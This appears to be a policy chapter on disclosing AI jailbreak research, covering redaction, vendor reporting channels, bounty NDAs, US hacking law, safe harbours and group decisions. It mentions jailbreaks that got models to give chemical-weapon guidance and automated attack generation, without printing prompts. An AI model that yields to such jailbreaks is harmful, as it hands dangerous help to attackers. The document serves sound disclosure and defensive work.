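*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds the exact prompts that got past the safeguards of commercial models, but offers them to researchers who ask. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) has a public set and a restricted set of materials. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) releases its code but withholds the full collection of successful attacks.

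| | Public | Withheld | Who can get the rest | Vendors warned before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Testing and scoring tools, records of the scores | Successful prompts and two of the five test goals | Researchers, on request | No |
| Schwarz | Method, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures | Full transcripts | Peer reviewers and affected companies | Yes |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Code, starting prompts, scoring rules | Full collection of successful attacks | Companies whose models they tested, on request | No |

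Schwarz's arrangement gives criminals the least help. When a model had written something close to a working attack, he replaced details such as file paths and commands with neutral placeholders. He kept the order of the steps, so a reader could see what had gone wrong, but a beginner couldn't run the redacted version.

The other two arrangements protect less than they seem to. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that people can use the released code to generate new attacks against any model they choose, so withholding the original collection mainly stops people who can't run code. Owiredu-Ashley lists the model that generated his attacks among his released materials, which raises the same problem.

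Alotaibi and Ahmed say they notified no vendor because they tested well-known harmful requests from public benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and used techniques from published papers. Owiredu-Ashley gives a similar reason. But a company that has read about a technique may not know that it still works on its current model. The researchers could have told the company in a short private report, with little effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they intend to warn vendors before submitting any future work that includes previously unreported kinds of attack.

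### How a cryptographic commitment works

If Pereira withholds her prompts, a sceptic may suspect that she will alter the evidence in her favour before anyone sees it. Schwarz suggests a cryptographic commitment, which lets a reviewer confirm that the withheld data haven't changed.

The usual method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out an unknown file from its hash. Pereira could use one as follows:

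1. She puts her prompts and the models' answers into one file and adds a long random number.
2. She calculates the file's hash and prints it in her paper.
3. When a reviewer later asks for the evidence, she sends him the whole file, including the random number.
4. He calculates the hash himself. If it matches the printed one, he has the same file that she had when she published.

The random number prevents guessing. If Pereira had committed only to the name of the company with the weakest safeguards, a stranger could have hashed each of the four names and seen which one matched. With the random number included, the stranger would have to guess that too.

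A researcher who publishes a single hash of all her prompts has to show a reviewer either the whole set or nothing. She could instead publish a separate hash for each of, say, 300 prompts, adding a different random number to each prompt before hashing it. The reviewer could then judge her claim by choosing 20 prompts to test, which would show him only a fifteenth of the dangerous material. If 30 of the 300 don't work, he has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them.

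The commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed since Pereira calculated the hash. The hash would still match if she had invented the models' answers or deleted her failed attempts beforehand, so the reviewer also has to run some of the prompts himself. Schwarz offers the commitment to reviewers and affected companies, but printing it in the paper would be better, because anyone who later obtained the file could then check it.

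### The MLCommons criteria for release

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, had to decide how much to reveal about a test that uses jailbreaks against eight downloadable models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, say that such decisions should take account of a weakness's possible consequences and four other things:

- severity: how much damage someone could do with it
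- transferability: whether it works on other models
- scalability: how easily someone could exploit it many times
- patchability: whether anyone can repair it

Pereira's program scores badly on transferability and scalability, since it works on four companies' models and can run all day. Its severity depends on the crimes it helps with. Patchability is good for the two large companies and poor for the fourth. The criteria have no weights or thresholds, so two careful people could apply them and disagree. Maple and colleagues also ask whether the information merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the work of exploiting it, and this test is easier to apply. Pereira's finding documents the weakness, while her program automates most of the work of exploiting it.

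In deciding what to publish themselves, they treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than the typical harm. They published each model's overall score but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. For weapons that can kill large numbers of people, they published only a combined result for all eight models, so that readers can't tell which model would help them most. They expect to reveal no more than this in future.

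MLCommons reached a different view on child sexual exploitation, although it considered the subject equally sensitive. Child-safety experts told it that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can attach reliable margins of error. This time it withheld the results for each model in every category, because its automated scoring still made too many mistakes and it had started from only 24 prompts per category.

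Another reason MLCommons kept the prompts secret is that a developer could otherwise train its model to refuse those particular prompts and get a better score without making the model any safer.

### Can outsiders check redacted work?

Withholding part of the work may prevent the people who most need to check a result from doing so. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same automated judge to decide whether each attack had worked and when to stop searching. If the judge counted a useless answer as a success, that error inflated the reported success rate. They say the most valuable further check would be to have an independent judge rescore a sample of the successes. Outsiders can use their code to generate and score new attacks, but can't rescore the originals without the withheld collection.

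MLCommons reserves its complete evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, which is reasonable if they actually examine it. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. That is better than no review, but a consortium member is less independent than a critic with no stake in the consortium.

Pereira can reduce the problem by publishing harmless examples, such as models breaking a ban on limericks. These would show anyone that her method gets past that rule, but they wouldn't show that the same models would give useful help with a burglary, so a trusted tester would still have to check the dangerous examples.

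### Who gets access on request?

Access on request tends to favour people with a well-known employer or a friend in the field. Owiredu-Ashley promises summaries of the two withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't say who verifies them. Schwarz says that access beyond reviewers and affected companies is neither automatic nor advertised. Both describe themselves as independent researchers, so they might have trouble qualifying under similar rules set by someone else.

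A researcher can make access fairer by publishing the conditions in advance, setting a deadline for answering requests and reporting how many she refuses. She should also ask an institution to keep a copy, because authors change jobs and stop answering e-mails. But wider access increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking the prompts, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 40% with fifty.

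This is a good reason to give different people different material. A university researcher checking whether Pereira counted her successes correctly may need only the models' answers, with the dangerous parts removed. The small firm's engineers need some working prompts to test a filter, but its customers don't need the prompts or the answers.

### When a description is enough

Redaction fails if readers can rebuild what the researcher left out. Students at Brown University did this with GPT-2, and by 2026 AI agents run by Cambridge professor Anil Madhavapeddy could find a software flaw from a rough hint. Describing a discovery most helps attackers who can apply it but couldn't have made it. Once one of them posts a working version online, people with no skill can use it too.

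Redaction therefore mostly delays attackers, and how useful the delay is depends on what others do with it. Suppose criminals would need two months to rebuild Pereira's program from her explanation, and the two large companies need six weeks to block the attack. Leaving out the program would then protect those companies' models until the repair was ready, even if she published the explanation immediately. The fourth company's model may get only those two months of protection. If she thinks criminals could rebuild the program in an afternoon, she should delay the explanation as well, or publish only the finding.

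Pereira still has reason to withhold part of the method, even if a few people will reconstruct it from the paper. Many criminals will never try, and some who try will fail.

### Restricting a whole system: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, a report from the American public radio station KIOS, quotes the company's claim that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 selected companies and organisations access so that they could repair important software first. It said it had no plans to release the model to the public, but hoped eventually to offer similarly capable ones safely.

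This differs from redacting a paper because Anthropic withheld an ability, while Pereira would be withholding facts. A clever reader might rebuild her program from an explanation, but not Mythos Preview from a press release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor its users and cut off their access, whereas Pereira can't take back a file she has sent.

Rivals can still build a similar model. According to KIOS, the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and criminals can copy a downloadable model and remove its safeguards. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, warned that once downloadable models catch up, criminals could use them to find flaws and write attack code. If the gap was that small, Anthropic gave its partners a head start of less than a year, which helps them only if they can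 repair the flaws they find.

The Linux Foundation was among the 50, and its head, Jim Zemlin, hoped the model would help overworked maintainers with repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, was not included. He said that Anthropic had left out many critical projects, "things that are actually cornerstones of the Internet", and he thought AI was still worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. Even without Mythos Preview, his team found and fixed more security flaws in the first three months of 2026 than in either of the two previous years. It had help from outside reports, many of them probably produced with publicly available AI models, which criminals could also use.

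The restriction also made Anthropic's claims harder to check, since most outsiders couldn't test whether the model was as dangerous as the company said. Those who could test it depended on Anthropic for continued access, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about anything embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access in staged releases, so that auditors needn't fear losing it over unflattering results. Such a board could also have heard Stenberg's case for including curl. It would have to work quickly, because the head start lasts less than a year and three months spent choosing the first users would use up more than a quarter of it.

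## Reporting a flaw without losing the right to publish

Delay and partial release both depend on a private report to the companies. Many people would say Pereira has a duty to make one before she publishes anything.

That duty is fair only on two conditions. First, someone at the company must receive the report and be able to act on it. Otherwise customers wait longer for a warning and get nothing in return. Second, Pereira must remain free to publish afterwards. If a company can silence her permanently, she loses her paper, and customers may never learn that the safeguards they relied on failed.

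### Which flaws companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, tested the first condition. They took 264 AI companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's rules on reporting flaws. Of these companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports. Another 16% published rules but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96 (36%).

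Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how many of them accepted some of the kinds of flaw they named, and how many excluded some.

| Kind of flaw | Accept it | Exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
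| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies seem most willing to receive reports of flaws that harm them or their customers, though the numbers are small. Nine of the ten companies that mention model extraction, which can expose their trade secrets, want reports of it. Eight of the eleven that mention jailbreaks, which mostly endanger third parties, don't accept reports of them through these programmes.

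The companies gave other reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security, seven regarded some reported "attacks" as a model's expected behaviour, and five objected that outsiders' results couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first point is true of Google's other users, but a user could still use a jailbroken model to help rob someone. The second is a fair reason not to promise a complete fix, though a company can still block the prompts in a report.

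Piao and colleagues collected the policies by August 2025 and could study only public ones. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy didn't mention them. Companies that build models were much better prepared than the rest, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Pereira's two large companies therefore probably accept reports, though perhaps not about jailbreaks.

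Many products run on a model that another company built. A researcher who breaks such a product may not know whose model it uses, and the company that sells the product may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues want companies that sell these products either to forward reports to the model's maker or to tell researchers where to send them.

### An address is not always a channel

A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the options for reporting jailbreaks were still poor. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their disclosure programmes. They tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button under the chatbot's answer and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe a method, and Google doesn't guarantee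 that it will act on reports submitted through the form.

SpaceXAI provides an e-mail address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that one of the company's models had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have read his message and acted on it, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't know whether to keep waiting.

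Anthropic lists two e-mail addresses for reporting jailbreaks, one in its *Voluntary commitments* and one in its security policy of May 2026, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside a bounty programme has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons. In the policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules. But it puts jailbreaks outside the scope of the programme, so Pereira couldn't safely assume that either promise covers her.

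Companies have made some progress. Their bounties had not focused on jailbreaks until 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In a May 2025 update to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was also accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

### Confidentiality without an end date

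The bounty that grew out of these efforts offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats from Anthropic's models (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). A researcher has to apply and, if Anthropic accepts her, sign a non-disclosure agreement. She may then tell people that the programme exists and that she belongs to it, but she may not describe any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

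Anthropic's terms for other kinds of flaw are much more open. Its security policy covers ordinary software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's separate programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

| | Software flaws | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Almost anyone | Anyone | People Anthropic accepts |
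| Payment | Yes | No | Up to $35,000 |
| Publication | After Anthropic confirms in writing | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Telling other affected companies | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the last two columns. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, and Anthropic needed to show that it handled jailbreak reports well. It also published a draft scale for grading the jailbreaks. Whatever the reason, the open programme shows that a company can invite jailbreak reports without demanding permanent silence.

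In its policy on software flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until it gives written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a researcher who follows these terms could wait indefinitely, a problem that fixed embargo deadlines solve.

Suppose one of the large companies in Pereira's case offered her an agreement like the one for biological threats. If she signed it and submitted her jailbreak, she still could not publish even the bare finding after the company blocked her prompts. She also might not be free to warn the other three companies. Anthropic's published summary of its terms makes no exception for a jailbreak that a researcher found before joining, so she should settle that point before signing.

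OpenAI's terms seem similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company's statement that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and wonders why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

### What the companies can say for themselves

There is a good case for keeping some of this material secret. Early publication of a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons could contribute to many deaths, which a later fix would not undo. Anthropic also gives participants a list of dangerous questions to test, and publishing that list would not help any customer. Even after a fix, old prompts can help an attacker devise new ones. A researcher who dislikes the terms can refuse the money and remain free to publish.

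These reasons justify withholding the prompts, answers and questions, perhaps permanently, but not the bare finding, for example that an outsider found a universal jailbreak in March and the company blocked it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

Strict terms can also cause the early publication that companies fear. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of accepting such terms. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, much of the reaction on Hacker News was hostile. One commenter with a close interest in the subject thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away, and only the companies know how many apply.

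Google argues that such flaws need long-term work. That is a reason to allow time for a repair, but not to agree to delay publication with no end date, because customers need a warning in the meantime.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. The grade can affect how urgently a company responds as well as what it pays. A company that boasts of withstanding outside tests has a reason to call a successful attack minor. The researcher has the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings more money and credit. An independent expert who could hear appeals would be a better judge than either.

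Some companies may prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence. Fear of such lawsuits would explain unanswered e-mails, but so would an overworked safety team, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that a company ignored a report for legal reasons.

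### When testing a model might break the law

A researcher who reports a jailbreak also admits that she made one. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) works out how two of the Act's rules might apply to someone who attacks a machine learning service she has paid to use.

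The first rule forbids getting information from a computer without permission or by going beyond the permission given. The second forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Breaking either rule is a crime, and the victim can also sue.

In 2020 American appeals courts disagreed about when a user exceeded their permission to use a system. Three had adopted a narrow reading, which required getting past a technical barrier. Four had adopted a broad one, under which using a system for an improper purpose was enough, and breaking its terms of service could count. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed terms based on Google's, which banned reverse engineering and disrupting the service, among other things.

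| Attack | Breaks the access rule, read narrowly? | Breaks the access rule, read broadly? | Breaks the damage rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model misreads it | No | No | No |
| Copying a model, or inferring its training data, from its answers | No | Possibly | No |
| Making a model do a task its owner never intended | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning a model through users' feedback | No | Possibly | Yes |
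| Tampering with models that other people download | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Exploiting flaws in the software around a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They wrote before ChatGPT and didn't consider chatbot jailbreaks. Pereira's jailbreak is most like the attack in the first row, since she only sends messages and reads the answers. But that attack looked safe partly because the assumed terms didn't forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that by March 2024 the terms of most leading AI companies forbade jailbreaks. Under the broad reading, breaking those terms could have been a crime.

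The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look someone up in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for this purpose. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this result and welcomed it. They argued that treating a breach of terms of service as hacking mostly deters researchers who would report flaws, because criminals ignore the terms anyway.

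The ruling makes Pereira much safer, but some legal risk remains. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. The case also didn't involve the damage rule. A company's lawyer could compare her jailbreak to the attack in the third row, because both make a model do something its owner never intended. That comparison seems weak when the jailbreak affects only her own conversation.

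In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This helps researchers, but the department can change the policy and can't stop a company from suing them. The policy concerns security flaws, so it covers testing for jailbreaks more clearly than testing for racial bias. Some model outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to produce or possess even for research.

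### Contracts, accounts and a letter to Felten

A company that can't use the hacking law can still sue for breach of contract or, more simply, close the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist without explanation after he showed that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. He co-wrote the proposal, and the team withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't check how typical his experience was.

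The same team describes how uncertainty affects what people study and publish. Some researchers share findings only with close friends, and some choose milder attacks because they are less likely to cause trouble. Many work on models they can download, which don't require an account that could be suspended. These observations come from informal discussions among people who still do this work, so, as the team admits, they leave out anyone the risk had already deterred.

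Copyright law has produced the best-known threat. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove its watermarks, hidden signals in recordings meant to control copying. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues reported that they had succeeded. They gave up any claim to the prize money because accepting it required signing a confidentiality agreement.

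In April 2001, shortly before Edward Felten's team was due to present its paper, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America warned him that publishing it could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The team withdrew the paper. The industry then said it had never intended to sue. The team asked a court to confirm its right to publish, and presented the work that August. In November the court dismissed the case, so other researchers got no ruling to rely on.

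Felten's team faced much the same choice as people who find jailbreaks today. They could take money and stay silent, or publish and face legal risk. Refusing to sign doesn't end the danger. A single letter delayed their paper by about four months, although nobody sued them. They also had Princeton behind them and lawyers willing to take the case, while Pereira might have neither institutional support nor a lawyer.

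The Digital Millennium Copyright Act still worries people who test AI. Longpre and colleagues mention a petition to exempt research on bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, partly because it thought the main obstacle to this research was companies' control over their own platforms.

### How a safe harbour would work

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies remove these risks by promising two kinds of safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the testing as authorised under the hacking law, makes no claim under the copyright law, and waives any terms of service that forbid such testing. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company states publicly that she acted in good faith.

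Under the technical one, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of such researchers. This is harder, because Pereira's messages look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, give them access through its own account and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could suspend accounts as usual but give reasons, hear appeals and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

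Advance approval spares Pereira an interruption, but it favours people who belong to an institution. Hobbyists can also use appeals, but a three-week suspension in the middle of an experiment can ruin the results. A company could reasonably offer both advance approval and appeals.

In return, the researcher reports flaws promptly, keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoids touching other people's data. Longpre and colleagues think the promise would not protect criminals, because it depends on what a person did, not on whether they call themselves a researcher.

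A legal safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call independent judgement of good faith the most important condition of the safe harbour. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors and other companies, such as a film studio whose copyright is at stake, can still take legal action.

Companies have adopted part of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope still somewhat unclear. In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those whose policies did not. But a clause that covers stolen passwords may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy of May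 2026 still makes protection depend on the company's "sole determination", the kind of wording Longpre and colleagues wanted the company to drop.

### One report for several companies

A safe harbour would let Pereira contact all four companies without fear, but she would still have to find four reporting channels and fill in four forms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) summarises a shared system that Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed in 2025. Researchers would send a standard report to a coordination centre, which would label it by subject. Companies and agencies would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta might receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency might receive every report about cybersecurity.

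*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed with a working tool. The team first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and few collected the exact model version and how the user had accessed it, which developers need to reproduce the problem. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

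With FLARE-AI, Pereira would report her jailbreak as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does, FLARE-AI directs her to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime.
2. She describes the flaw and names the affected models. Six fields are compulsory, and the form shows others only if they apply to her case.
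3. The program writes a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests recipients, such as the developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. She chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it herself.

The program doesn't store the reports centrally, so there is no single collection of unrepaired jailbreaks for criminals to steal. She should still send working prompts only to companies that can use them, and a description to everyone else.

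FLARE-AI's developers report that several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it has been available since July 2026. They consider it an early step because it depends on companies choosing to respond. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even after delivery, the small firm could still ignore a FLARE-AI report, just as it ignored Pereira's e-mails, and a company could still ask her to sign an agreement before discussing the flaw.

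### Narrower agreements and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want companies to change the agreements too. A narrower agreement would still cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but it would let the researcher describe her work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. It would also let her tell governments and other affected companies about the flaw. They also ask each company to accept reports all year and to publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it.

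If Pereira signed such an agreement, she could still publish her finding but not her prompts, which she has good reason to withhold anyway. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already offers similar freedom. Its programme for biological threats accepts reports all year but keeps the old confidentiality terms.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a standard scale, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then set a limited embargo, help the companies share fixes, and support the researcher in publishing once the embargo ended. The companies would fund the researcher's reward. The clearing house would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them.

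This would solve a problem that Pereira can't solve alone, since none of the four companies can set a date for the others. It would also give her someone to turn to if a company disputed the severity of her finding. Publishing the figures would put some pressure on slow companies without revealing any prompts.

The clearing house would also have weaknesses. If the companies paid its costs as well as the rewards, it might hesitate to publish figures that embarrassed them. If it kept working jailbreaks on file, it would become a valuable target for attackers. Checking everyone's identity would exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting her own company's model. For models like the fourth company's, which no embargo can make safe, it would have to decide both when a researcher could publish and what she should leave out.

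As of August 2026 it was still a proposal, though some of its parts exist. CERT/CC can receive reports through FLARE-AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use that arrangement.

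## Who should decide: the researcher, reviewers or the state

Until a clearing house exists, whoever holds a draft decides what happens to it. Pereira can ask for advice, but nobody can stop her from posting her program tonight. Colleagues, conference reviewers and government officials could all take part, and each group tends to make different mistakes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers have independently found the same jailbreak, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each considers the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes, which is enough to do the damage.

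Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on her own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for the group. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that something similar happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

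The 65% figure assumes that the ten researchers make mistakes independently. If they all believed a vendor's false claim to have fixed the flaw, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 10%. Real researchers also gain credit by publishing first, which makes the problem worse because the one who goes ahead may be the most ambitious of the ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Sandberg gives some practical versions in *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message. A group that can't manage anything more complex can pick one member at random to decide, which in the example would cut the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 10%. If even that is impossible, each person should defer to what the group would probably think. Sandberg adds that he intuitively dislikes this conclusion.

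Pereira doesn't know whether she belongs to such a group. If she learned that five other teams had found her jailbreak a year ago and kept it quiet, she would have reason to doubt her judgement. But if she knows only that nobody has published it, that might be because nobody else has found it. A reader commenting on *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* asked whether learning from other people's behaviour in this way answers Bostrom and colleagues or is just a version of their principle. It seems to be a version, and it works only when a researcher can see what the others did.

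### The danger of a veto

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose releasing the work would do more good than harm, and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If a single objection can stop publication, the group has a 65% chance of suppressing useful work.

A rule between these extremes does much better. The table uses the same invented error rate.

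| How many of the ten must approve | Chance that harmful work gets out | Chance that useful work is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Almost zero |
| At least three | 7% | Almost zero |
| At least six | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 65% |

Pereira is unlikely to find ten people who understand her work and can keep it confidential. But if she asked three and followed the majority, she would go wrong only about 3% of the time in either direction. She should ask them separately, because the first person to speak at a meeting can lead the others into the same mistake. She also shouldn't give any of the four companies a veto, because the most easily embarrassed one would then decide for everyone.

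These figures overstate how well committees decide, because they assume that every member is equally competent and has no stake in the answer. Who belongs to the group can matter more than how many votes a decision needs. In the dispute over Matt Blaze's master-key attack, the locksmiths knew most about locks, but most of those who wrote to him wanted the method kept secret. A vote among them would probably have kept customers uninformed.

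*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends people who act alone, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Galileo would have had trouble getting a committee's approval. This is a fair warning against treating consensus as proof, but the historical record probably overstates how often dissenters are right. People remember the lone dissenter who was right, and they rarely hear about a disaster that was avoided because others kept quiet. Galileo's findings also gave nobody the means to rob anyone, so his example supports publishing Pereira's finding much more than releasing her program.

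### Review by other researchers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, has issued six recommendations on publishing AI research responsibly. It addressed them to individual researchers, the heads of research organisations, and conferences and journals, because one group's caution can achieve little if the others don't cooperate. For example, a conference that requires authors to release all data might reject a paper because the team withheld its training data for safety. A company might delay a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without them.

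The Partnership on AI also asks whether researchers are the right people to judge the risks of their own work, since few have any training in risk assessment. It suggests a pool of outside experts, including security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities, who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. Pereira could find her three advisers in such a pool. The agreements should stop the experts from leaking her prompts but, unlike the jailbreak bounties, should not stop her from publishing.

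Another suggestion is for authors to submit a discussion of risks to a conference without publishing it. Reviewers could then consider in detail how criminals might use the work, without giving criminals a list of ideas. But readers couldn't check whether the authors had considered the risks seriously.

The Partnership on AI acknowledges several problems with review. Researchers will avoid a slow process, so review needs a quick way to clear low-risk papers. Large organisations are more likely than small ones to have the resources for it. Incentives can also bias decisions for or against publication, because academics need publications, while a cautious reviewer may find it safest to say no.

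Conferences already have some of this power. A reviewer can ask whether the authors warned the vendor, require them to remove working prompts, or recommend rejection. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS began to require authors to consider how their research could harm society as well as benefit it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors in its calls for papers that warning vendors 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations, and that longer delays should be exceptional. USENIX Security has asked authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to either share their artifacts or justify withholding them.

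Those last two requirements could conflict in Pereira's case. She would have to explain why she was withholding her program, and a reviewer who cares mainly about replication might not accept the explanation. Conferences could help by stating that a trusted tester's confirmation can replace public code when the code is dangerous.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, limit what reviewers can prevent. If Pereira posts hers with the program attached and then submits it to a conference, the reviewers will spend months judging something that criminals could already have downloaded. If they reject it, she loses a conference publication, but the program stays online.

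Conferences could recover some influence by refusing papers whose authors had already released dangerous artifacts without warning vendors or taking independent advice. Most doctoral students would take this rule seriously, because they need publications at leading conferences to get a job. It would have no effect on a hobbyist who posts jailbreaks for fun. Conferences would also have to word it carefully to avoid punishing someone who published after a vendor had ignored her for 90 days.

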